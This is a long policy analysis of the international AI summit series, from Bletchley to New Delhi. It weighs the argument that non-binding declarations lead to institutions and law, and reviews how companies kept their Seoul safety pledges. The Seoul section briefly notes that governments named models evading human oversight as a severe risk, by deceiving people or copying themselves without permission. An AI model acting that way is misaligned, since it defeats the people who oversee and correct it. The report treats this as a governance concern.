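# How AI governance researchers defend summit declarations as first steps

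## The AI summits and the argument that weak agreements can lead to stronger ones

The AI summit series is a set of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in Britain in November 2023. At every summit so far, governments have endorsed a declaration that sets out shared concerns and aims but creates no legal duty. Several researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, defend the early declarations as first steps. They argue that non-binding agreements can lead to evidence, institutions and eventually binding rules. Critics think the declarations are mostly symbolic.

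### The summits so far

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI (general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence). South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), and 16 AI companies signed separate voluntary pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. France hosted the third, which had a much wider agenda, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which classes the output of the whole series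 as soft law, notes that the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris text. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 countries and international organisations as endorsers, including the United States and China.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

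### Neither binding nor checkable

A text is binding when states have accepted a legal duty to follow it. It is verifiable when outsiders can find out whether a party has kept its promise, which requires a promise specific enough that a breach would be clear and someone with the access to check.

Summit declarations have neither property. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" AI developers to be open about their plans, and undertake to act "as appropriate". It is hard to say what would count as breaking these commitments. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025) records that the European Commission had told member states that any statement from the Paris summit would be "a non-binding instrument".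 The New Delhi endorsers mostly "take note" of initiatives, which the text labels voluntary. The summits also have no permanent office. The host government supplies the staff, so nobody is responsible for following up on promises between summits.

A commitment can be checkable without being binding, and vice versa. The Seoul pledges bind no company, but each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, and anyone can check whether the document exists. The framework is a plan for measuring severe risks from the company's models and for what it will do when they pass a threshold. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a treaty meant to bind the states that ratify it, but Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, points out that it has no robust machinery for reporting on compliance or enforcing it.

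### Who the defenders are

The defenders work at a few institutions whose researchers often write together. These include GovAI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which works on threats to humanity's survival, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence are both at Cambridge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has defended the Bletchley Declaration with some reservations, has worked at both Cambridge centres.

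The researchers who defend the summit process have ties to it. In November 2024 GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, co-hosted a conference at which companies reported on their safety frameworks. Two months later *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI article by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, listed that conference as part of the progress on the Seoul pledges. The fullest defence of the summits is an Oxford memo of January 2025 with 30 authors. One is Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. The memo lists the commissioning of that report among the summits' achievements. Two other authors work at Google DeepMind, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo.

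People this close to the summits know things that outsiders don't, but they also have reasons to think the summits went well. The three main texts are also less independent than they appear, because four of the five GovAI authors signed the Oxford memo, as did Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher whose paper is the other main source for the argument. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

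### Two accounts of why the summits work

In their Oxford memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) attribute the series' success to three things. First, the summits filled a niche by concentrating on "advanced AI", while the OECD, the G7 and the UN all deal with AI in general. The memo defines advanced AI much as others define frontier AI, but also includes specialised systems. Second, the summits took place regularly, even without a formal structure, which held governments and companies to account between meetings. Third, the attendance of heads of government put pressure on companies to give safety more priority, and the summits "empowered internal safety teams", according to the memo.

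These are causal claims, and the support for them is thin. The memo describes itself as a policy briefing, not academic research. It was written when only two summits had happened, and it gives no example to support its point about internal safety teams. It also concedes that the high-level engagement it credits to the flexible format might have come from the personal efforts of the British and French leaders, and it says the early summits benefited from hosts who already had expertise in AI safety. If so, the success depended on particular governments and might not continue under other hosts.

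Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says the summits have three purposes. They let governments share evidence and build a common understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, including with China. They give governments a "hook" for their own announcements. They are also a forum for harmonising national rules and for reaching agreements between companies and governments.

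His example of the hook is President Biden's executive order on AI, which came out just before Bletchley. The Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from that month, instead describes the order as having "effectively pre-empted the summit". The timing fits both readings, and choosing between them would require knowing whether the White House would have published the order that autumn without the summit.

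Belfield is also the most explicit about where the steps are supposed to lead. He wants an international agency for frontier AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Government institutes would first test models and then pool their methods. Governments would next agree on safeguards at the summits, then start monitoring compliance, and finally try out audits of data centres. Verification therefore begins only at the fourth of five stages, and its mildest form is checking that companies have published what they said they would. He thinks self-interest will move states from one stage to the next, because no government wants others to undercut its standards and companies would rather face one set of tests than a dozen. He expects the process to take years or decades.

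### The argument in four links

None of these researchers presents the argument as a chain. This report reconstructs it as four links because each can fail while the others hold. In this reconstruction, governments first agree on words about risk. Those words then lead them to commission evidence and set up bodies. Third, repeated meetings turn promises into deadlines. Finally, the voluntary practices of companies and institutes supply the content of later law.

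Dennis and colleagues stress that at Bletchley a coalition including China acknowledged for the first time that frontier AI carries particular safety risks, and that the summit series is the only AI forum outside the UN in which China considers itself a founding member. The case that this shared wording can lead to stronger agreements would be weaker if governments stopped repeating it at later summits, or if they had signed only because it was too vague to disagree with. Belfield responds to a similar objection from critics of the nuclear analogy, who say that the major powers agreed about the nuclear problem in 1957 but have no such agreement about AI. He sees "a remarkable degree of agreement" that frontier AI could threaten national security, but he grants that there is no scientific consensus yet and looks to the institutes' tests to supply the evidence. The agreement therefore comes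 before much of the evidence for it, and new evidence could weaken or strengthen it.

The next step in the argument is that declarations lead to institutions. In a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament after Bletchley, the government listed a "State of the Science" report under Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report, and the launch of the world's first AI Safety Institute. But evidence from GovAI's own researchers suggests that the institute would have existed anyway. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe how the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 shook confidence in Britain's light-touch approach, and how the government responded by setting up the institute and hosting the summit. If the same worry led to both, the declaration didn't produce the institute. The report is better evidence for the defenders, since it came out of the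 summit itself.

Deadlines give the defenders their most concrete example. At Seoul, companies promised to have their safety frameworks ready for Paris, and Velasco and colleagues take this as proof that the regular cadence turned discussion into firm commitments. Governments also planned to develop proposals before Paris on the level at which risks from frontier models would count as severe. Deadlines stop working this way if they pass and nobody asks about them, or if the meetings are so far apart that they create little pressure. Dennis and colleagues thought a gap of six to nine months might suit the speed of AI progress. The first two gaps were about that long, but the next was a year, and the gap between New Delhi and Geneva will be sixteen months.

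The last step, from voluntary practice to law, matters most for the argument and has had the least time to occur. Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, built on the summit commitments. Belfield cites an older precedent, the IAEA. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Today the safeguards are extensive, inspections can be intrusive, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states belong to the agency.

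The IAEA is a good precedent for weak rules growing stronger, but it started further along than the summits. It had a founding treaty from the beginning, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later backed it, as Belfield notes. It was a legal body that acquired tougher powers, while the summits would first have to produce such a body. A legislature that ignored the companies' frameworks when writing rules would be evidence against the link between those frameworks and legislation. It would be worse for the defenders if a legislature cited the frameworks as a reason to write no rules.

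### The objection, and the reply that binding rules were not on offer

That last possibility is close to the general objection that declarations let governments look active while they put off binding rules. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls the summits a "governance spectacle" in which symbolic gestures hide the need for enforceable rules, and she warns that voluntary norms leave companies free to choose which guidelines to follow. She partly agrees with the defenders, describing the Bletchley Declaration as "an important first step" and voluntary commitments as crucial early on. But she thinks summits should launch binding agreements, and that these have not.

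After the New Delhi summit, Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* made a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that declarations piled up while governments scaled back regulation, and that only a binding global agreement will do. But it attributes the retreat to the Trump administration, corporate lobbying in Brussels and commercial competition, none of which needed a summit declaration as cover. Evidence that declarations delay rules, rather than merely fail to produce them, would be a case where a government could have adopted a rule but settled for a declaration.

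Britain is the closest candidate. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it hosted the summit and built the institute but did not regulate the development of frontier AI, and the government elected in 2024 promised to do so but had not by July 2025. But British ministers had been avoiding new AI rules since well before Bletchley, so the declaration can't have been the original cause of their reluctance and at most made it easier to maintain.

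Defenders reply that stronger terms were not available. Dennis and colleagues write that more ambitious commitments were not "currently politically feasible" and that asking for too much too soon could drive participants away. They were writing about Paris a few weeks before the summit, as a new US administration was arriving, so their argument applies less directly to Bletchley. Events around Paris are consistent with it, though. China had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, and the United States and Britain then declined to sign the Paris statement, even though neither text was binding. A binding treaty would presumably have attracted fewer signatories.

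The Council of Europe convention, the one binding text on offer in these years, opened for signature ten months after Bletchley. Eighteen countries and the EU have signed it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), but as of March 2026 it had not yet become binding. Csernatoni doubted from the start that the BRICS+ group, which includes China, would want to join. The convention therefore helps the case for summit declarations more than it hurts it, at least where the alternative is a treaty that includes both the United States and China.

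The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. Britain needed no other government's consent to regulate the companies developing frontier AI on its soil, but it had not done so twenty months after the Bletchley summit.

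## The Bletchley Declaration and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's qualified defence of it

### The text and its signatories

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, starts with AI in general. The signatories list areas where AI is already in use, such as housing, employment, health and justice, and say it is urgent to deal with bias, privacy and human rights. They then turn to frontier AI, a term they extend to narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities.

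The signatories see two ways for such systems to do harm. People may misuse them, or the systems may act against human intentions, which the signatories call "issues of control". Part of the difficulty, they write, is that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. Defenders of the declaration most value its statement that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

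The signatories affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They also encourage developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the Science Media Centre in *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* that this wording suggested governments were continuing with voluntary regulation, which he thought "very likely to be insufficient".

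The declaration sets no limit on acceptable risk, names no test, and includes nothing about what a government should do if it finds a dangerous model. It also has no fixed threshold for frontier AI, whereas the EU's AI Act initially drew the line at models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The word "extinction" doesn't appear, although five months earlier the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. The text doesn't mention military uses either. The agenda at the end is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective" national policies, which may differ from country to country. The only date in the text is 2024, when the signatories promise to meet again.

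The 28 countries that signed alongside the EU include the United States, China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia. Three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two are Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Russia did not sign. New Zealand joined almost a year later, in October 2024.

### How China came to be invited

A key question for the organisers was whether to invite China, according to Ritchie and colleagues' history of British AI policy. Tensions between China and the United States were growing, and in October 2022 the US government had cut off China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Hawks in Britain's governing Conservative Party opposed an invitation. The team around Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, thought any agreement would mean far less without China's support, but they couldn't be sure China would accept.

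China accepted the invitation, and its delegation endorsed the declaration. The Next Web (2023) reported that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, sat side by side on stage at one session and each gave a speech. Ritchie and colleagues call this a landmark. But their history explains only why Britain invited China, not why China accepted, so it is hard to know what the Chinese signature meant.

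### What Ó hÉigeartaigh praised and what he doubted

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think voluntary promises would be enough. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any AI system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The declaration fell far short of that, but in his *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), dated 1 November, he still called it "an important step forward".

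Ó hÉigeartaigh found it "tremendously heartening" that countries as different as Kenya, the United States and China had agreed on these priorities, and he took it as a sign of "far more room for agreement than is often perceived". A week later, in *The AI Summit was a promising start* (University of Cambridge, 2023), he argued that any international effort to manage AI had to include China, because AI is a strategic priority there and will probably advance fast, and because he considered China's rules on generative AI among the most robust in the world.

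He also called the consensus "just the first step" and wrote that we "cannot rely on voluntary self-regulation" for technology this powerful. He wanted regulators with the expertise and power to intervene at every stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines, and he wanted national and international regulators to work together. The declaration provides for none of this. He named President Biden's executive order, the British government's AI taskforce and the EU's AI Act as useful preliminary steps, all of which came from governments acting at home or within the EU.

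The signatories relied heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that evaluations were important but thought the field was too immature to justify that reliance. Nobody knew how to guarantee the safety of a system that can take a wide range of actions in an open-ended environment, and he asked governments and companies to give outside researchers the resources to improve evaluation methods. He also feared that the summit would be "a flashy spectacle for a government on the wane".

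### The review of six companies

Ó hÉigeartaigh had some evidence for his distrust of self-regulation. Before the summit, the British government encouraged the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, as ministers later told Parliament, and released a 42-point outline of good practice for frontier AI developers. Ó hÉigeartaigh was on a team that quickly reviewed the six biggest AI companies against that outline.

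Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that none of the six companies met every standard. Meta and Amazon got lower "safety grades" than the others. All six had committed to AI safety research, but there were several practices that no company followed, including preparing responses to worst-case scenarios and letting outsiders scrutinise training data. In his comment of 1 November, he described the policies as a good step but said they still lacked key detail.

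The review has obvious limits. The policies were about a week old, and the companies may have had little time to respond to the government's outline, which was released only just before the summit. The team also judged what companies had published, which can be better or worse than what they do. Still, the companies knew that a summit on the safety of their products was days away, yet they left gaps that outsiders could find in a few days.

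The review also gives some support to the defenders' first-step argument. Outsiders could grade the companies because a government had published a standard and the companies had published policies, though no law required either. But both came from the preparations for the summit, not from the declaration.

### The tests he set

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. Between them, his two pieces ask for the following:

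- Governments should reach a consensus on international standards and monitoring. On 1 November he hoped for this at the next summit, in South Korea. A week later he was asking the South Korean and French summits to aim for a consensus on "international regulation".
- They should agree which standards have to be international and which each country can settle for itself.
- Academics, civil society and governments should oversee the companies' safety policies from outside.
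- China should remain part of the effort.
- Countries in the Global South should have seats at the table. Most of the world was absent from Bletchley, and he warned against "a club of wealthy countries doing AI" while everyone else has it done to them.

These tests vary in difficulty. A list of participants shows whether China came and how many poorer countries did. A "consensus" on standards is a looser target, since governments could claim to have reached one by signing another vague text. Monitoring is the most demanding, because companies or governments would have to let outsiders in.

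### "No progress"

The University of Oxford collected reactions from its academics in *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, and several were unimpressed. "Agreeing that AI is risky is no progress", wrote Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She argued that everybody already knew this, because AI was already harming people and researchers had worked on its ethics for years. In her view, the work of making AI respect human rights had yet to be done. She thought Biden's executive order was much more successful and suggested that Britain start by regulating AI within its own borders.

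This objection is partly right, because a declaration regulates nothing and researchers already knew what it said. But the defenders' claim is about governments. Researchers can know something for a decade before rival governments are willing to put it on record together, so it is still news when those governments do.

Véliz and Ó hÉigeartaigh also disagree less than her phrase suggests. She allowed that symbolism sometimes "weighs enough to make a difference", and she would count the summit a success if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement. He wanted regulators with real powers. But he was willing to give the declaration some credit before its results were known, and she wanted to see the results first.

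Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Next Web that the declaration would have no real impact on how governments regulate AI. She said the countries at Bletchley would not have agreed to it if it had contained any meaningful detail about regulation. If she is right, the defenders are correct that nothing stronger was available, but the agreement is also weaker evidence of what the governments believed. Bennett still thought the declaration was important as a signal that the countries were willing to cooperate.

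### Present harms

Other critics objected to the summit's focus on frontier AI. Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, said that this focus meant ignoring a decade of research on the harms of existing systems, and that frontier AI should not become an excuse for leaving those harms unregulated. Sandra Wachter, also at Oxford, considered job automation, discrimination and environmental damage more urgent, and saw no scientific evidence that AI was on a path to escaping human control. Elena Simperl of King's College London complained similarly about systems that had been in use for ten years and were "already doing real harms".

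John Tasioulas, who directs the institute where Véliz works, had the opposite impression of the text. He thought the signatories had stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Both readings have a basis in the declaration. Its opening paragraphs describe bias, privacy, fairness and human rights as critically important issues, but its agenda for action covers only frontier AI. The signatories did acknowledge present harms, so the charge that the text neglects them is right only about what the signatories planned to do.

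Ó hÉigeartaigh largely agreed with the critics here. He welcomed the passage on human rights and bias, and pointed out that these problems affect a huge range of systems in use today, many of which harm vulnerable communities. He wrote that work on frontier AI "must not detract" from dealing with these problems, and in his second piece he gave social bias, hate speech, and misinformation during elections as examples.

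That is a reasonable position, but it leaves open how to keep one concern from crowding out the other when ministers have limited time and money. Ciaran Martin, who once ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day at Bletchley, takes this problem more seriously in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (Blavatnik School of Government). A decade or two ago, he recalls, governments focused on the threat of a "Cyber 9/11", which never came, and paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft and disruption. He fears that hype about existential risk could lead to the same mistake with AI.

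Martin was nevertheless one of the summit's firmest defenders. He argues that the alternative to Bletchley was no summit at all and "was not a better summit", because Britain hadn't competed with other countries to host one, as cities do for the Olympics. He compares that alternative with the early internet, whose engineers never discussed how people might abuse it, and we still suffer cyberattacks as a result. Bletchley also created a community of officials who would meet again, and he thinks deadlines get bureaucracies moving. He writes that no set of rules could be called global without China's signature, and that excluding China would not have slowed its AI development.

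Martin's "nothing" is too strong, because the G7 had a code of conduct for AI developers, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and Biden's order had just come out. Bennett thought all three had more substance than the declaration. Martin's argument works better if he means that there would otherwise have been no high-level forum on frontier AI that included both the United States and China. Trager credited Britain on the same grounds, for creating something other than another G7.

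### Shared words and shared belief

In the sentence about catastrophic harm, the signatories affirm only that there is potential for it, so someone who puts the chance at one in three and someone who puts it at one in a million could both sign. Martin describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley between those who feared human extinction, optimists such as the delegation from Meta, and people like himself who saw a series of separate and mostly manageable problems. He calls this lack of consensus the most important challenge facing the summits. His account shows that people with very different beliefs could accept the same wording, but it doesn't show that the American and Chinese governments disagreed, because the camps he describes are mainly experts and companies.

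Signing also required little of a government. It might sign because it believes every word, because it wants a seat in a new forum, or because staying out would look bad. China's signature is still some evidence of its views, since it did not sign the Seoul Declaration six months later and so evidently doesn't endorse every text a host proposes. At a minimum, both governments were willing to say in public, alongside a rival, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and officials in either country can now quote that statement to their own side. The signatures don't show how likely either government thinks the harm is, or what it would give up to prevent it.

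Statements made outside the summits are better evidence of what people believe. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the US and China. Experts in both countries worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They also worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about systems escaping human control. This makes it more plausible that the shared sentence reflected a shared concern, though prominent experts don't necessarily speak for their governments.

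*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) interprets the two signatures more modestly, as recognition that international cooperation on AI matters. It also notes that both countries keep investing heavily in their own AI and trying to control the inputs it depends on. They could do both and still believe in a common danger.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has since written mostly about that rivalry, a subject that interested him before Bletchley. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not appear to have published an assessment of the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits, though he had set goals for the first two.

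In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China from the second half of 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that the supposed US-China race to AGI is really a race between American companies. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced that AGI is imminent, and that the government's priority is getting AI into use across the economy. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They conclude that there is "far more scope for cooperation than is often understood", which is nearly what Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the declaration in 2023. They mention the Paris summit only as the occasion when China launched its counterpart to the AI safety institutes. They also name obstacles, including the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes.

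He also co-wrote a paper on how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and closer ties with the military. Another co-author previewed the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* in May 2026, and quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The same article includes some contrary evidence. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI, and China's latest five-year plan cautiously mentions exploring ways to develop it.

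In 2025 China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, described Ó hÉigeartaigh as co-leading an AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose founders include Alibaba, Tencent and China's national cyber-emergency centre. This gives him contacts that few Western researchers have and a stake in cooperation with China going well.

His later work gives some reason to doubt that Bletchley revealed a shared belief. If Chinese policy advisers mostly don't think AGI is near, the officials who endorsed the word "catastrophic" may have been thinking of cyberattacks or biological weapons rather than the loss of control that led Ó hÉigeartaigh to sign a letter calling for a pause. The two governments could still cooperate on testing whether models help people make such weapons, but a joint limit on building AGI would require much more agreement.

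## What Bletchley and Seoul produced: company commitments, safety institutes and a scientific report

### The Seoul texts and China

Governments at the Seoul summit produced two texts besides the leaders' declaration, which ten countries and the EU signed. The leaders annexed to their declaration a statement of intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished both statements.

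The ministers were more specific than anyone had been at Bletchley. They named two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous: helping non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

Ritchie and colleagues write that China refrained from signing the leaders' declaration. But the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, so China's absence from the declaration is weak evidence about its views. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is stronger evidence. Chinese representatives took part in person in that day's discussions on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not sign the statement.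 India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia did, so the signatories were not only Western allies.

The British account doesn't explain why China stayed out. China may have objected to the planned thresholds for severe risk or to something unrelated. Either way, it endorsed the vague text in November 2023 but not the more detailed one six months later, which weakens the claim that shared wording leads to stronger agreements.

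### What the companies promised

The 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

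The companies promised that their safety frameworks, due by the Paris summit, would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated. Their strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds.

The companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop. The signatories also said that their approaches might change, and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them.

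Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward" in the UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He expected them to speed up the creation of shared standards, help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and inform policymaking. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the pledges, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. A government is unlikely to quote sceptics in a press release about its own summit, but these predictions can be compared with what happened.

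### Who kept the promise

Companies had until 10 February 2025 to meet the commitments they made at Seoul. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, compared each company's published policies with those commitments and gave each company a letter grade. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that in this assessment six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. According to The Midas Project, even the companies that had published everything required had vague risk thresholds.

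The grades are one organisation's opinion of how good the policies are. It is easier to establish whether a company has published a framework, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework. This was the easiest promise to keep, but only ten of the original 16 companies had kept it ten months after the deadline. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute had published none. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that the two Chinese companies that joined later had not published one.

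Some of the other ten would have published frameworks anyway. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Ritchie and colleagues say the Seoul pledges drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. But more than half of the frameworks that existed by November 2025 had been announced that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the expert review. That is roughly what we would expect if the Paris deadline had worked. The EU's AI Act was also in force by then, so the summit doesn't deserve all the credit, but I think the defenders' point about deadlines holds for the companies that adopted frameworks late.

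The content of the frameworks is less impressive than their number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young field. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development.

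The promise to stop has fared worst. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, although the companies could argue that they had reserved the right to make this sort of change. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework.

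The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI training. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the index's reviewers share its concerns about advanced AI. But one of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager, directs the Oxford initiative behind the fullest defence of the summits.

### From pledges to law

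Companies in the EU and California now have legal reasons to write safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

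Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*, for example, describes one framework for complying with SB 53 and other regulation, and a separate voluntary policy that can go further than the law requires. It lists the Seoul commitments alongside both.

This is the best evidence for the last link in the first-step argument, from voluntary practice to law. Companies invented these frameworks, governments promoted them at Seoul, and legislators then made them compulsory for some developers. Hendrycks's prediction looks right so far. It is unclear how much Seoul contributed, since lawmakers could have copied the idea from the three companies that had frameworks before the summit. More plausibly, the summit helped by spreading the practice, which made it harder for a company to argue that writing a framework was impractical.

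The California approach also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to make vaguer promises, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

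### Who checks

The most serious objection to the Seoul pledges is that nobody verifies them. The companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether the companies follow their frameworks. A year later, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that it often remained unclear whether companies were following their frameworks.

Garfinkel would answer that publication lets the public judge, and to some extent it has. The Midas Project, SaferAI (where Stelling and colleagues worked) and the Future of Life Institute could compare companies only because the companies had published their policies, which is also how outsiders noticed the retreat from pausing. Publication also exposed a possible breach of the Seoul text. The signatories promised to give reasons when they changed their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that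 some commitments had become weaker without clear justification.

But readers can't tell from a framework whether the company ran the tests it describes, or ran them properly. There is some reason for concern, because a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can inspect a company's security.

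One remedy is to have an independent party review whether a company complies with its framework. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to this by May 2025. Such reviews would provide real verification, but a company that volunteers for one can usually choose the reviewer and decide what to publish.

### The safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government funded with £100 million in spring 2023, before he announced the summit. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the taskforce's aims included "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models, and that its operating model came from Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. In June, when Sunak announced the summit, the government shifted the taskforce towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had warned about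 the race to build AGI, to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit.

The money therefore came before the summit, but the focus on safety came with the plan to hold one, so the two are hard to separate. The institute soon impressed at least one company it tested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found that it moved as quickly as a startup.

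The network of safety institutes is easier to credit to the summits. The United States announced its own institute at Bletchley, and by the Seoul summit Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would set up theirs, according to CSIS. The statement of intent signed at Seoul called for a network, which started work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not members, and Kenya is a member but did not sign. These governments might have cooperated anyway, but the network followed unusually directly from a summit text.

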